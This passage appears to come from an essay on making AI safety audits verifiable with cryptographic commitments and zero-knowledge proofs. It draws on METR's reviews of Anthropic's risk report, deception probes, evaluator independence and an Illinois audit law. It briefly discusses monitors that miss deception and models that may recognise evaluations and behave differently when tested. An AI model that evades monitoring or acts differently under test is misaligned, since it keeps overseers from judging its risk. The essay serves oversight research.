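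Careful researchers can do the same thing without meaning to. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that if they had built probes from many SAEs and kept the one that did best on the test data, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat the alternatives. They avoided this by choosing their methods on separate data. Chen fixed many of the analyses and decision rules in advance and labeled the ones added later.

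A developer can use commitments to make such discipline checkable. Before the auditor draws the prompts, the developer commits to every layer, probe and threshold it will use. It then proves every result, including the unfavourable ones. Readers know how many tests were run and can apply a stricter significance level to each. If each of the 20 useless tests had to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 4.9%.

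The sampling margins from the earlier audit need the same correction. With one probe and 3,000 prompts, there was at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the measured rate was more than 3.4 percentage points too low. With 20 probes, the chance that at least one measured rate is that much too low is at most 2%. Reporting all 20 adds little proving time because they can all use the activations from the same runs.

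None of this covers what the developer did before it made the list. It could have tried a thousand probes on its own prompts and listed the 20 that fired least. Fresh prompts protect readers from a lucky sample, but a probe that misses deception will miss it on fresh prompts too. A proof can show that the developer ran a particular calculation, but not that it ran no others.

The auditor can take away some of the developer's freedom by specifying the transcripts, layer and training method used to build the probe. The developer would then prove that it built its probe this way from the committed weights. For common types of linear probe, the duality argument described earlier might keep such a proof short. An auditor inside the company can also read the logs of past experiments and ask researchers what else they tried. The logs can be incomplete and researchers can lie, but hiding a thousand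 trials is harder when several colleagues know about them.

### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR's October 2026 review is a useful test of how much of a real audit consists of checking calculations. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

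Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

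Only that last conclusion clearly depended on withheld material. A proof covering the monitor's performance on those examples could have given outsiders the same information, but someone would first have had to know that the examples were worth asking about. The other conclusions depended mostly on how one weighs different kinds of evidence.

The report's structure explains why. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in every context. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Measurements on the weights, which a developer could prove, fall under the last of these. Another claim is that Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter, and no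 calculation on the weights could establish that. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In March, METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that models may recognise them.

A METR team now has much better access, similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

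METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain even with access to private evidence, because much of it was open to several plausible interpretations. Outside readers had even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

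The statement proved by a zero-knowledge proof has to be public, so the proof can't help when that statement is as sensitive as the information being hidden. METR notes that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

### Which of an auditor's tasks a proof replaces

| Task | Can a proof take it over? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
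| Choosing questions | No | Decide which measurements would be informative and define them exactly |
| Exploring the model | No | Follow up surprises with new tests |
| Interpreting results | No | Rule out other explanations and weigh the evidence |
| Checking execution | Yes, for anything with a predicate | Inspect the equations and the checking program |
| Keeping secrets | Largely | Limit what the published results reveal |
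| Reporting | The numbers only | Choose the wording and include the caveats |

Proofs are least suited to exploration, because the developer has to know the question before it can prove the answer. An auditor could explore by running their own code in a secure enclave, but some discoveries come from talking to people. In one review, outsiders' follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication that nobody had set out to test for, about how its training methods might make its models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

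Checking execution is a smaller part of the job, but auditors currently do it badly. Outside reviewers have had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and their current methods would fail against a developer determined to deceive them. A proof would remove the need for that assumption for any answer that is a calculation on committed data.

### A check that does not depend on who performs it

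Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied.

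The October review was critical enough to suggest that these ties don't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. But outsiders can't tell what a reviewer without such ties would have written, and when the evidence is secret, they can't redo the work to find out.

A proof avoids this problem for the calculations it covers. The checking program gives the same answer no matter who runs it or pays for it. A rival company, a journalist or a foreign government can repeat the check without asking the developer for access. The developer doesn't have to trust an auditor with the weights, and can't influence the result by threatening to hire a different auditor.

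A friendly auditor could still choose easy questions. But the questions are part of the public statement being proved, so critics can see that they were easy. With a confidential audit, critics may never learn what the auditor asked.

Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra concludes that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Proofs would let readers check some of the results without relying on the evaluators' honesty.

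Cotra also objects to putting verification first. She thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are far too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather see third parties form hypotheses and find creative ways to test them. If she is right, a developer with a perfect prover would currently have few important claims to use it on.

### Safety cases that outsiders can check later

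A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A 2026 proposal would make the evidence in an AI developer's safety case checkable in three steps:

1. The developer makes a hash of each released version part of the model's name and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the system card's tests inside a secure enclave, which records the inputs and complete transcripts in a form nobody can change.
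3. It deposits the exact model with a third party, which releases it under conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models are ahead on every risk the developer tracks.

Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs. Afterwards, anyone could check the model against its hash and repeat the tests.

Unlike the proofs, the delayed release of the weights would let outsiders build their own deception probes, suppress directions of their own choosing and discover whether the developer's probe had missed deception. A developer that expects such scrutiny in a few years has a reason to be careful now. But the findings would come too late for people who used the model in the meantime, and some developers may never agree to release their weights. The complete record in the second step would prevent a developer from leaving out unfavourable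 results of the recorded tests, but it wouldn't include anything the developer tried beforehand.

### Could a proof count towards the Illinois audit?

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

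Several law firms have summarised what the audit involves:

- **Subject:** The auditor assesses the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins describe the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied".
- **Access:** The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as Wilson Sonsini explain.
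- **Competence:** The auditor needs demonstrated technical expertise and has to follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- **Independence:** In McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it was signed, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee, and the fee may not depend on the result.

A proof can't replace the auditor, because the law requires a qualified third party. But a proof could probably serve as evidence for part of the audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues intend their proofs as input to an auditor's decision about compliance.

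Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a deception probe on every new model and delay the release if the probe fires on more than 2% of responses. A proof against a dated fingerprint would show that a given model stayed within the limit. The auditor would still have to find out whether the developer ran the test before deciding on the release, whether it released that same model, and whether anyone would have stopped the release if the result had been bad. Auditors use documents and interviews to answer these questions about how the company works.

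Secrecy is also a weaker argument for proofs here than elsewhere, because the auditor is entitled to see unredacted material. Proofs would most help people who read only the published documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer's transparency reports must contain machine-readable summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, which are meant to make claims about models easier to verify. A developer could attach a proof and the model's fingerprint to each figure in such a summary, so that anyone could check the figures without waiting for the annual audit.
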